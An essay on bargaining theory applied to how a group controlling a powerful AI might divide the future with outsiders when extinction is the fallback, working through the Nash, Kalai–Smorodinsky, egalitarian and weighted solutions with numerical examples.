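# Extinction or value-free AI as the fallback in bargaining over the future

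## What is being bargained over, and what happens if no one agrees?

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how parties who want different things settle on one outcome when all of them would lose by failing to agree. Some writers on artificial intelligence apply it to the question of what a very powerful AI system should do with the future. The troubling case is one in which a single group, perhaps a company or a government, can decide what the system will do, and its plan gives everyone outside the group very little. When the outsiders complain, the group answers that without an agreement, rivals will race, somebody will launch an unsafe system, and everyone will die. If this is true, even the worst-treated outsider gains from the plan, which raises the question of whether the outsiders have to accept it.

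In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) described a scenario in which two nations, allies or adversaries, must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. If they cannot agree on its policy, each builds its own machine, starting an arms race that leaves both with less time to check that their machines are safe. Critch also expected parties to be more likely to abandon complicated negotiations, which is one reason to want a simple theory of bargaining.

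### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for what such a system should aim at is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a way for programmers to avoid imposing their own values on everyone else. He starts by distinguishing what people ask for from what they want. Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense Fred's volition is for box B. Extrapolated volition takes this idea much further, to what a person would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

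CEV would do this for all of humankind at once, and the AI would act where the extrapolated wishes agree. Strength of feeling counts as well as numbers. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The programmers get no larger vote than anyone else. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example of the result. Nearly everyone, on reflection, might want not to be turned into paperclips, but no amount of reflection would make them agree on pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent the paperclip outcome and not intervene over toppings. The same account presents CEV as something that people who disagree can sign up to before any of them knows what it will recommend.

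The more recent *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) shares CEV's aim of looking past people's present choices, but objects that CEV cannot start until someone has solved the whole problem of extrapolation.

Aggregation covers any rule that turns many people's utilities or volitions into one choice of future, and CEV is an ambitious case. Less ambitious cases are already in use. Developers of language models collect human judgments of a model's answers and fit a single score to them, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) analyses that whole procedure as aggregation. Anyone choosing such a rule has to decide how much each person counts. A commenter on the Arbital page observed that equal weight for every living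 person is only one candidate, alongside weight by present influence or weight for future generations, and that equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter suggested that if the purpose is to avoid a fight, the natural course is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. How much is enough depends on what each person would have after walking away, so choosing the weights becomes a bargaining problem.

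### Utility, agreements and the fallback

The standard theory begins with *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which describes each party by a utility function, a set of numbers representing how that party ranks prospects, including gambles. The scale is set by assigning 0 to one outcome and 1 to a better one. The utility of anything in between is the probability at which the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble that gives the better outcome with that probability and the worse one otherwise. For example, if having no car is 0 and having a Cadillac is 1, a Buick has a utility of 0.6 for someone who would trade it for a 60 per cent chance of a Cadillac but not for a smaller chance.

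The choice of the two reference outcomes was arbitrary. If a function u describes a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions, as they are on the Celsius scale. An outcome with a utility of zero need not be worthless, and if two people both score 0.5, we cannot tell from their scores which of them is better off.

The agreement set contains every combination of utilities the parties could reach by agreeing. Nash assumed it is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, because parties can always agree to toss a coin between two agreements and so reach the points in between.

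What each party gets if they do not agree is called the disagreement point in game theory, or more plainly the fallback. Nash thought it natural to set each party's utility to zero there, and *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes this as the common practice. Some rules for choosing an agreement depend heavily on where the fallback lies, and others ignore it. A plain sum of utilities ignores it, because adding ten points to one person's utility for every possible future raises every total by ten and leaves the ranking of futures unchanged. A rule that multiplies the parties' gains depends on it, because gains have to be measured from some starting point. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) calls the multiplying rule "contractualist" for this kind of reason, since the rule builds on agreement and what counts as a gain depends on what each party could have had without one.

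Nash restricted his paper to cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In his example, Bill and Jack barter a book, a pen, a knife and other small goods. If they fail to agree, each keeps what he brought. People who face a group with a powerful AI have no assurance of keeping what they have, since the group can harm them without their consent.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes what a party would have if the other did not exist from what it would have if talks between them failed. Bargaining guarantees a party only the second. In Mohseni's model, humanity bargains with the AI itself, though if the AI remains a tool, the other party is the people who control it. Humans who hold a share x of all resources get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are. Before AI,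 humans hold all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. If talks fail, they lose some fraction of that.

Suppose humans would lose everything without an agreement, so that their fallback payoff is 0, as it is with extinction. Suppose also that AI makes resources ten times as productive and the agreement leaves humans 5 per cent of them. Their payoff is then about 0.39, which is far above the fallback but well below what they had before AI was built. Whether they have gained depends on which of these two baselines is used, so anyone who defends an agreement because everyone gains has already chosen a baseline.

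### Extinction and the value-free AI future

Writers often use "extinction" for two different events. In one, humanity dies, nothing that acts on a purpose is left in the universe, and the resources people might have used lie idle. In the other, a value-free AI future, humanity loses the world to an AI that keeps pursuing goals that realise nothing any human party values. Yudkowsky's early examples include an AI that learned to make people smile and covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Paperclips, a deliberately pointless goal, later became the stock case. According to *Being nicer than Clippy*, Yudkowsky chose something so abstract to break his audience's temptation to sympathise with the machine's preferences.

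Analysts usually score both extinction and value-free AI at zero for everybody. The zero point on each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so placing it at extinction assumes nothing about her preferences. Once it is there, scoring a universe full of paperclips at zero as well implies that she is indifferent between that universe and an empty one.

The usual argument for the claim is that no resources serve her purposes in either event, so both are worth the same to her as receiving no resources. This is plausible for many people, but bargaining theory does not imply it, and someone who suspects that the AI's activity might itself contain happiness or suffering has a reason to deny it.

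### Two parties and a divisible future

For example, two parties, A and B, divide all the resources that an AI could ever reach. A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. A's utility is √x and B's is 1 − x, so each party has a utility of 1 if it gets everything. If they do not agree, both get zero utility, so the fallback is the point (0, 0).

| A's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
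| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 81% | 0.90 | 0.19 |

A's square-root utility makes A risk-averse. A quarter of the resources gives A a utility of one half, so A is indifferent between a certain quarter and a gamble with equal chances of everything and extinction. B would trade a certain quarter for any chance of everything better than one in four. A modest share satisfies most of A's wants, as it might for someone who mainly hopes for long and good lives for the people around her. B has a project that benefits as much from the last galaxy as from the first. Mohseni's model similarly gives the humans diminishing returns and gives the AI constant returns when it neither needs nor cares about them.

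Since u_A = √x, A's share is u_A², and B's utility is whatever remains:

u_B = 1 − u_A²

This curve is the efficient frontier. Every point on it is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Agreements below the curve are wasteful. If A and B each took a quarter of the universe and left half idle, their utilities would be 0.5 and 0.25, although B could have had 0.75 without making A worse off. A coin toss for the whole universe is also wasteful, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, while an equal split gives B the same 0.5 and A 0.71.

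Individual rationality is the condition that no party ends up below the fallback. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, distinguishes this usual form from a strict one that requires every party to gain, and points out that efficiency and individual rationality do not imply each other. Leaving half the universe idle is individually rational but inefficient. If A could secure a utility of 0.5 without B's help, a split of the whole universe that gave A one per cent would be efficient, but A would reject it. With a fallback of (0, 0), no split can leave a party below the fallback, so every split of the whole universe that gives both parties something is efficient and individually rational.

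Critch shows that an AI policy is efficient, meaning it lies on the frontier, exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. The multiplier on each party's utility is its welfare weight, so bargaining over shares is equivalent to bargaining over weights. The weights can stay fixed here because A and B hold the same beliefs. When beliefs differ, Critch finds that an efficient AI must shift priority over time towards whichever party better predicts what the AI observes.

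In this simplified example, A cares only about A's share and is indifferent to what B does with the rest. If B took everything, A would score zero, the same as if everyone had died. The model's assumptions about A and B therefore rule out any agreement that is worse for A than extinction.

### Better than extinction, permissible to impose, obligatory to accept

Suppose B controls the AI and proposes the split that leaves A one per cent. Discussions of such proposals tend to conflate three claims. Yudkowsky's essay touches on all three briefly. He would rather press on despite complaints of unfairness than let humanity perish, he gives the programmers no extra vote, and he would let them shut the AI down but not steer it.

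The claim that the split is better than extinction is about outcomes. In the example, A gets 0.1 instead of 0, and B gets 0.99 instead of 0.

The split is better than extinction for both A and B, but that does not entitle B to impose it. A split that left A with ten per cent, or with half, would also be better than extinction for both. The comparison with extinction supports all of these splits equally, so it cannot explain why B is entitled to choose the one that suits B best. B needs a further argument, such as that B built the system or that there is no time to negotiate.

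It can be true that A must accept B's offer even if B has no right to make it. A hostage's family may be wise to pay a ransom, and may even owe it to the other hostages to pay, though the kidnapper has no right to the money. Conversely, a government may have the right to build a road through a village whose residents have no obligation to stop campaigning against it. "A must accept" can also mean either that refusing would be foolish, because A prefers 0.1 to 0, or that refusing would wrong other people, because everyone else would die too. If A and B were the only people in the world, refusing could be foolish but would hardly wrong anyone. In the case that opened this discussion, the lives of billions of other people depend on A's answer.

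## What do the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions choose when the fallback is worth nothing?

When extinction is the fallback and both parties score it at zero, efficiency and individual rationality still leave A and B almost the whole frontier to choose from. To narrow the choice, theorists propose axioms, which are further properties a sensible rule should have, and work out which rules satisfy all of them. In bargaining theory, a "solution" is any rule that selects one agreement from an agreement set, given a fallback.

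Nash meant his solution to describe what two rational people could expect from bargaining. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes another reading, in which a solution is advice an arbitrator might give, and warns that an axiom suited to one application may not suit another. The difference matters to A because a rule could accurately predict how little A will get and still be a poor guide to how much A should get.

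### Nash's axioms

Nash imposed four conditions on a solution.

- Efficiency: the chosen agreement is Pareto efficient.
- Symmetry: if the agreement set looks the same when the parties swap places, and their fallbacks are equal, they get equal utilities. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility does not change which agreement the rule chooses.
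- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the rule still chooses it.

Nash's barter example shows why he wanted scale invariance. His solution has Bill give Jack the book, whip, ball and bat in return for the pen, toy and knife. In the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This doesn't show that Bill did better, because the units are arbitrary. Under scale invariance, the same goods change hands whichever units we use.

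Nash defended the independence axiom by arguing that if two rational people would regard a bargain as fair given a wide range of options, they should also be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the other options. Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms.

Exactly one rule satisfies all of them. It chooses, from the agreements that leave nobody below the fallback, the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains:

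max ∏(u_i − d_i)

Here u_i is party i's utility from the agreement and d_i is that party's utility at the fallback. When the fallback is worth zero to everyone, the d terms disappear and the rule multiplies the utilities themselves.

In the example, A's utility is √x and B's is 1 − x, so the quantity to maximise is √x(1 − x). Setting its derivative to zero gives

(1 − x) / (2√x) = √x

and so 1 − x = 2x, which means that x = 1/3. A gets a third of the universe and a utility of 0.577, and B gets two thirds and a utility of 0.667. The product is 0.385. An equal split would bring it down to 0.354, and the split that leaves A one per cent has a product of only 0.099. Kıbrıs applies the same two utility functions to a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join, and gets the same answer of one third.

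### Why the axioms force the product

The proof is short, and the example is enough to show how it works. Multiply A's utility by √3 and B's by 3/2. Scale invariance allows this, and it moves the Nash solution to the convenient point (1, 1). If v_A and v_B are the rescaled utilities, the frontier becomes

v_B = 3/2 − v_A²/2

and adding v_A to both sides and rearranging gives

v_A + v_B = 2 − (v_A − 1)²/2.

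The total can therefore never exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only at (1, 1).

If A and B could choose any pair of non-negative utilities that add up to 2 or less, their agreement set would be a triangle on a graph. The triangle is symmetric, so the parties must get equal utilities, and efficiency requires the total to be 2. The solution for the triangle is therefore (1, 1). The real agreement set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives its solution is also (1, 1). Undoing the rescaling gives 0.577 for A and 0.667 for B.

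The same steps work for any convex agreement set. Once we rescale the utilities so that the largest product is at (1, 1), no available agreement can have a total above 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1, which is supposed to be the largest. So the triangle encloses the set, and the rest of the argument follows.

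### Why the more easily satisfied party gets less

A and B get different shares because their utility functions differ; the symmetry axiom gives them equal weight. If both valued resources at a constant rate, as B does, or both had square-root utilities, the Nash solution would be an equal split. Kıbrıs reports a general theorem that a party's Nash payoff rises when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, which Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981.

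Starting from an equal split, moving 1 per cent of the universe from B to A would raise A's utility by about 1 per cent and lower B's by about 2 per cent. The product of their utilities would fall, so resources should move towards B instead. At x = 1/3 the two effects balance at about 1.5 per cent each. A gains proportionally less from extra resources because she already has most of what she wants.

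Another way to understand the Nash solution is to ask how much risk of extinction each party would accept to get its way. Suppose A demands half and B offers a third. If A accepts the third, she gets a utility of 0.577 for certain, while holding out could bring either 0.707 or extinction. Holding out is worth it for her only if the risk of extinction is below about 18 per cent. B would get 0.5 by conceding and 0.667 by prevailing, so B can rationally hold out until the risk reaches 25 per cent. If the party that tolerates less risk gives way, A gives way. Now suppose A asks for a third and B offers a quarter. A would tolerate a 13 per cent risk and B only 11 per cent, so B gives way. At the Nash solution, neither party can use the risk of extinction to push the other any further.

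Models of the haggling itself also support the product. Kıbrıs describes a game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, in which two parties take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts. The only penalty for refusing is delay. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in 1986 that as the parties become more patient, the result approaches the Nash solution. This makes a third for A a reasonable forecast if A can make counter-offers. It doesn't support a forecast about a group that controls an AI and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

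Risk aversion doesn't always hurt a bargainer. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) studies bargains in which the agreement might leave someone worse off than no agreement would. A more cautious party then needs better terms to compensate for that risk. Agreements between A and B never carry this risk, so A's caution only hurts her.

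As advice from an arbitrator, this part of Nash's theory is harder to defend. A has done nothing to deserve a smaller share. She merely dislikes gambling with the future and needs fewer galaxies to live as she wishes. The rule also gives her a reason to lie. If A could pass herself off as someone with constant returns, she would get half of the universe and a true utility of 0.707. Kıbrıs cites a more general result, proved by Crawford and Varian in 1979. Under the Nash rule, each party does best to declare the least risk-averse utility function consistent with its ranking of sure outcomes, and when there is a single good to divide, they end up splitting it equally. An AI that extrapolated A's volition for itself would not have to rely on what she declared, so her lie would fail and she would get a third again.

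### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Independence of irrelevant alternatives causes trouble when the most one party could get changes. Suppose that A, for some physical reason, could never use more than a third of the universe. This rules out every agreement with x above 1/3, but x = 1/3 is still available, so the Nash solution doesn't change. A now gets everything she could have hoped for, while B still gives up a third of what B could have hoped for. It seems odd that the limit on A makes no difference to the terms.

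In everyday life, a choice sometimes depends on what else was on offer. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) repeats an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest politely takes nothing if one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple if there are two. Removing the spare apple changes the guest's choice, even though the guest would only have eaten one.

The rule now named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky takes each party's best hopes into account. The construction begins with the ideal point, which pairs the most that A could get with the most that B could get, in each case without pushing the other party below the fallback. In the original example, A could at best have the whole universe and a utility of 1, and so could B, so the ideal point is (1, 1). They cannot both have this, of course. Draw a straight line from the fallback to the ideal point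 and take the last point on the line that the parties can actually reach. In symbols, if a_A and a_B are the coordinates of the ideal point, the solution is the efficient agreement at which

(u_A − d_A) / (a_A − d_A) = (u_B − d_B) / (a_B − d_B).

Each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. With a fallback of (0, 0) and an ideal point of (1, 1), this reduces to equal utilities:

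√x = 1 − x

Substituting s for √x turns this into s² + s − 1 = 0, whose positive root is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A's share is s², or about 0.382, and both parties have a utility of about 0.618.

This gives A about five percentage points more of the universe than the Nash solution does. She still gets less than half of the resources, because she needs fewer of them than B does to get 61.8 per cent of the way from extinction to having everything. Kıbrıs notes that greater risk aversion lowers a party's payoff under this rule too. If A can use no more than a third of the resources, her best possible utility drops to 0.577, the line tilts towards B, and A's share falls to about 21 per cent. Each party then gets 79 per cent of its best possible gain.

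### Monotonicity in place of independence

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that their rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms for two parties. Three are Nash's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. The fourth, individual monotonicity, replaces Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, if the agreement set grows but the most that A could hope for stays the same, B must not end up with less than before. The same holds with the parties swapped.

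The Nash solution violates this condition. Suppose B is as before, but A's utility now rises steadily to 0.75 at a quarter of the universe, then more slowly to 1 at the whole universe. The Nash solution gives A a quarter, and both parties have a utility of 0.75. Now suppose the AI discovers how to meet A's wants with fewer resources, so that her utility rises steadily to 1 at a share of 30 per cent. Every split is at least as good for both parties as it was before the discovery. But the Nash solution now gives A 30 per cent, and B's utility drops from 0.75 to 0.70.

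Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both parties would have started at 0.75 and risen to about 0.77. That both gain seems to me the stronger consideration in choosing a rule for a long future, because the range of possible agreements will keep growing as people learn more, and a party that can lose from discoveries has a motive to obstruct them.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's proof that no other rule satisfies their axioms, as Kıbrıs presents it, uses a smaller symmetric set inside the agreement set, whereas Nash used a larger symmetric set that encloses it. In the original example, the smaller set is a kite with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 1). By symmetry and efficiency, its solution is (0.618, 0.618). Expanding the kite to the full agreement set leaves the ideal point at (1, 1), so by monotonicity neither party can end up with less than 0.618. Since (0.618, 0.618) is on the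 frontier of the full set, neither can get more without the other getting less, so the solution for the full set must be the same point.

### Three or more parties

Nash's theorem extends easily to any number of parties, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's does not. Roth's 1979 paper *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* gives an example uncomfortably close to the situation considered here.

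In a story version of the example, A and B want incompatible things, while a newcomer, C, only wants humanity to survive. The utilities of A, B and C are (1, 0, 1) if A gets her way and (0, 1, 1) if B gets his. The fallback is extinction, at (0, 0, 0), and the only other possibilities are lotteries among these three outcomes. Each party's best possible utility is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires all three to have the same utility. But C's utility is always the sum of A's and B's, so the three can be equal only if all are zero, and the rule therefore selects extinction.

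Nobody would accept this. The rule fails in this way only when C cannot be made worse off without hurting A or B. Roth points out that if the parties could throw utility away, the rule would at least avoid outcomes that everyone could improve on. It would then give each party a half, which is still wasteful because A and B can get a half each by tossing a coin while C gets 1.

Roth proved that with three or more parties, no solution can be efficient, symmetric and monotonic, even if monotonicity applies only when everyone's best hopes stay the same. In the story, every efficient agreement gives C a utility of 1. Suppose the agreement set grows to include every combination in which no one has more than 1 and the three utilities add up to no more than 2. It now includes agreements that satisfy A and B completely at C's expense. The enlarged set is symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule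 must give each party two thirds. C's utility falls from 1 to two thirds, even though the options have only expanded and each party's best hope is still 1.

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, fixed the rule by giving up some of the monotonicity. His version measures each party's gain as a fraction of its best possible gain, then makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. For A, B and C this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), as does the Nash solution. C gets 1 because this takes nothing away from A or B.

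The plain Kalai–Smorodinsky rule stays efficient for any number of parties when they only divide resources and anything one of them gives up can benefit the others. It can be inefficient when the parties also bargain over goods they share, most obviously survival.

### Equal gains and the largest total

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both avoid comparing one person's utility with another's. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai 1977) studies rules that do compare them. The simplest is the egalitarian solution, which gives every party the same gain over the fallback and makes that gain as large as possible. It satisfies a stronger monotonicity condition than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. No party ever loses when the set of possible agreements expands, even if the expansion changes the most that any party could get.

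In the example, equal gains means √x = 1 − x again, so the egalitarian solution is also x = 0.382. It matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because we chose to measure both parties' utilities from 0 to 1. If we measured B's utility from 0 to 10 instead, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would not change, but the egalitarian solution would require √x = 10(1 − x), and A's share would rise to about 90 per cent.

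Adding up the utilities has the same weakness. The unweighted sum, √x + 1 − x, is largest at x = 1/4, where the utilities are 0.5 and 0.75. If B's scale ran to 10, the sum would be largest when A's share was 0.25%. The same change of units therefore moves the egalitarian solution towards A and the largest sum towards B. To use either rule, we need a reason to think that a unit of A's utility matters as much as a unit of B's, and we can't get one from preferences over gambles.

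| Rule | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | A's welfare weight when B's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 25% | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.00 |
| Nash | 33.3% | 0.577 | 0.667 | 1.15 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38.2% | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1.24 |
| Egalitarian | 38.2% | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1.24 |

The last column gives the weight on A's utility at which an AI maximising a weighted sum of utilities would choose the same split. On these scales, the weights are not far apart under any of the rules.

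Peitler and Schlag defend choosing the largest sum, provided that each person's scale runs from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best. In an example they borrow from Pearce (2021), four of five kindergarten children would prefer 1,001 toys to 1,000, but the fifth child would die if they got the extra toys. Counting preferences favours the toys four to one. If the scales include alternatives in which each of the other children dies, one more toy is a tiny fraction of anybody's scale, and the sum favours saving the fifth child. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of the rule from axioms, one that sets the scales by the available alternatives and one that sets them by everything that could conceivably happen. If A and B can each get anything from extinction to the whole universe, the version based on available alternatives gives the quarter in the table.

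They object that neither bargaining solution can come from a rational social preference, meaning a ranking of futures that handles gambles as consistently as Nash assumed individuals do. For example, if either A or B takes the whole universe, the product of their utilities is 1 × 0, or zero. A coin toss between these two outcomes gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. Anyone who ranks futures by the product therefore prefers the toss to both of its possible results. Nash's own account of individual preferences rules this out, because it says a gamble between two equally good prospects should be exactly as good as either.

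This is a good reason not to build an AI that ranks futures by multiplying utilities, but a weaker objection to multiplying them once to settle the terms of the bargain. A and B could agree on the Nash split, find the welfare weights that produce it, and have the AI maximise the weighted sum from then on without being inconsistent about gambles.

### What a worthless fallback changes

Extinction is an unusual fallback because it is also the worst outcome for both parties in the example. Unlike Bill and Jack, A and B keep nothing if they fail to agree.

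Nash ruled out choosing the fallback by assuming efficiency. People worried about an arms race might hesitate to assume this, because they fear the parties will waste what they could have shared. Roth showed in 1977 that the assumption is unnecessary. If we replace efficiency with strict individual rationality, which requires every party to do better than the fallback, and keep Nash's other three axioms, the Nash solution is still the only one that satisfies them all.

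Suppose a rule chose a wasteful agreement that leaves half the universe idle, with utilities of (0.5, 0.25), although (0.5, 0.75) was available. Now divide all of B's utilities by three. The better agreement moves to (0.5, 0.25), where the wasteful one was, and the whole shrunken set of agreements lies inside the original. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule must still choose (0.5, 0.25). But by scale invariance, its choice must shrink along with everything else, to (0.5, 0.083). The rule can't do both, so it can't have chosen a wasteful agreement.

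The only point this argument doesn't rule out is (0, 0), because zero divided by three is still zero. Strict individual rationality excludes that point, but the weak version allows it, since it only requires that nobody end up below the fallback. A rule that always selected the fallback would meet this weak condition and would also be symmetric, scale-invariant and independent of irrelevant alternatives. When extinction is the fallback, a rule that recommended extinction in every case would therefore pass. Roth adds that the Nash solution is again the only one left if we exclude the rule that always chooses the fallback.

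If everyone must gain and Nash's other three axioms hold, A gets a third, so the fact that everyone gains is not enough to justify giving A one per cent. To defend the smaller figure, B has to reject one of those three axioms, most likely symmetry. Without symmetry, the Nash product can be weighted so that B's gain counts for more.

In these models, the fact that B built the AI and controls it matters only if it changes the fallback or the agreement set, though B might argue that it should count regardless. Two negotiations with the same agreement set and the same fallback get the same solution, even if they differ in every other respect. Who did the work, who needs the resources more and how many people each party represents make no difference unless they change the agreement set or the fallback. Kıbrıs notes that critics have attacked this feature of the theory, which is known as welfarism.

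So if B would die along with A when talks fail, controlling the machine gives B no advantage under either solution. Both fallbacks are then zero, and the split depends only on the shape of the agreement set, which in this example comes from how quickly each party's wants are satisfied. B would do better if he could secure part of the future without A's agreement, but then he could not also claim that refusal means extinction for everyone.

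## How unequal can an agreement be and still leave everyone better off than extinction?

When extinction is worth zero to both parties, B can cut A's share to almost nothing and still leave her better off than she would be without an agreement. Even a millionth of the universe would give A a utility of 0.001. As long as nobody would rather die than live in any of the futures on offer, strict individual rationality excludes only the two ends of the frontier, where one party takes everything, and the weak version allows even those.

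### Giving A a tenth of the weight

B could write the inequality directly into the AI's goal. Suppose he has it maximise

w·u_A + (1 − w)·u_B

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is A's welfare weight. Substituting √x and 1 − x for the two utilities and setting the derivative to zero gives

√x = w / (2(1 − w))

provided the right-hand side is no more than 1. The left-hand side is A's utility. If w = 0.1, her utility is 0.1/1.8, or about 0.056, and squaring this gives her share, about 0.3 per cent of the universe. B's utility is 0.997. The deal is efficient and both parties gain from it.

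A utility of 0.056 means A is indifferent between this deal and a gamble with a 5.6 per cent chance of getting the whole universe and a 94.4 per cent chance of extinction. B would refuse to swap the deal for a gamble on the whole universe with even a 0.4 per cent risk of extinction. So both prefer the deal to extinction, but they have very different stakes in keeping it.

Raising w moves resources towards A, and at w = 2/3 she has everything. B then gets nothing, even though his utility still has a third of the weight. A, however, gets something at any positive weight, because her square-root utility rises so steeply near zero that a small enough amount of resources always adds more to the weighted sum if it goes to her than if it goes to B. If A had constant returns, as B does, any weight below one half would leave her with nothing. The requirement that everyone gain would then rule out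 w = 0.1, but only because A had become harder to satisfy.

Like the unweighted sum, the deal depends on how we scale the utilities. If A's utility ran from 0 to 10, the same weight would give her about 31 per cent of the universe. A developer's promise to weight everybody equally therefore means very little unless the developer also commits to a way of measuring each person's utility.

With extinction as the fallback, A has no minimum share that she would insist on. A better fallback would protect her. If she could secure a utility of 0.3 without B's help, she would reject any share below 9 per cent, and B would have to set w to at least 0.375.

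### Any split can be a Nash solution

Almost any deal B could have proposed would be a Nash solution with unequal bargaining weights, so the fact that his deal is one does little to justify it.

Kalai showed in 1977 what happens if we drop symmetry from Nash's axioms. As *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) restates the result, the solution maximises a product in which each party's gain has its own positive exponent and the exponents add up to 1. These exponents are the bargaining weights. Nash's own solution is the special case in which they are equal. If A's bargaining weight is β, the product for A and B is

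u_A^β · u_B^(1 − β)

and it is largest when x = β/(2 − β). Equal weights give A a third, as before. Solving for β instead gives β = 2x/(1 + x), so for any share between nothing and everything there is a bargaining weight that makes it the solution. For the deal with w = 0.1, A's bargaining weight is about 0.6 per cent.

| A's welfare weight | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | A's bargaining weight |
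|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003% | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.056 | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 4.6% | 0.214 | 0.954 | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.500 | 0.750 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 0.750 | 0.438 | 72% |

The same holds for any number of parties and any convex agreement set. Take an efficient agreement that gives each party i a gain of g_i* over the fallback. Because the set is convex, there are welfare weights w_i, none of them negative, for which no other agreement has a larger weighted sum. Now set each party's bargaining weight to its share of that sum:

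β_i = w_i g_i* / Σ_j w_j g_j*

For any other agreement that leaves nobody below the fallback, with gains g_i,

∏ (g_i / g_i*)^β_i ≤ Σ β_i (g_i / g_i*) = Σ w_i g_i / Σ w_j g_j* ≤ 1.

The first step holds because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. The last holds because the original agreement has the largest weighted sum. So no other agreement has a larger weighted product, which is what we wanted to prove. (At some corners of an agreement set, the only welfare weights that work give somebody a weight of zero, and that party's bargaining weight is then zero too. Between A and B this happens only at the ends of the frontier.)

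A's bargaining weight is so much smaller than her welfare weight because the formula multiplies each party's welfare weight by their gain, which gives 0.1 × 0.056 for A and 0.9 × 0.997 for B. Changing the units of A's utility would change her welfare weight but leave her bargaining weight at 0.6 per cent, so the bargaining weight is the better measure of how lopsided a deal is.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, also call the weighted solution meaningless without a mechanism for setting the weights, since it can reach every point on the frontier. They take their mechanism from psychophysics. Each party opens with a claim and tolerates an offer that falls short of it by a fixed fraction of the gain. When both fractions are small, bargaining leads to a weighted Nash solution in which the less tolerant party has the larger weight. For A to have a bargaining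 weight of 0.6 per cent, A would have to tolerate proportional losses about 160 times as large as B would. This might explain how such an unequal deal came about, but B's lower tolerance doesn't entitle him to more of the future.

### What symmetry assumes

Giving A a third and giving A 0.3 per cent are both efficient, and both leave everyone better off than extinction, so we need the symmetry axiom to choose between them. Anyone who thinks B's deal is unfair therefore needs a reason to accept symmetry, and the fact that the alternative is extinction doesn't give them one.

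The case for symmetry depends on what the solution is for. Nash read symmetry as equal bargaining skill. That is an assumption about the parties, and it fails in a forecast if one of them controls the AI and the other can only say yes or no. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2024) imposes symmetry as a normative requirement to treat every member of the group fairly, and relaxes it for applications in which bargaining power differs. On the normative reading, B can't reject symmetry just because he controls the AI; he would have to show that controlling it gives him a claim to more.

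Even someone who accepts symmetry has to decide whether to treat people or parties alike. According to *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, Kalai also showed that any problem with unequal weights reduces to an ordinary Nash problem with more players. A's 0.6 per cent is what she would get as one person facing about 160 people who share B's utility function and fate. If B represented 160 times as many people as A, his deal would be the symmetric one. But in the case that prompts the worry, the outsiders are the larger group. If A stood for eight billion people and B for a company of eight thousand, and everyone on each side shared that side's utility, weighting people equally would leave the company about two millionths of the universe, while weighting the parties equally would leave it two thirds.

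### Harsanyi's theorem

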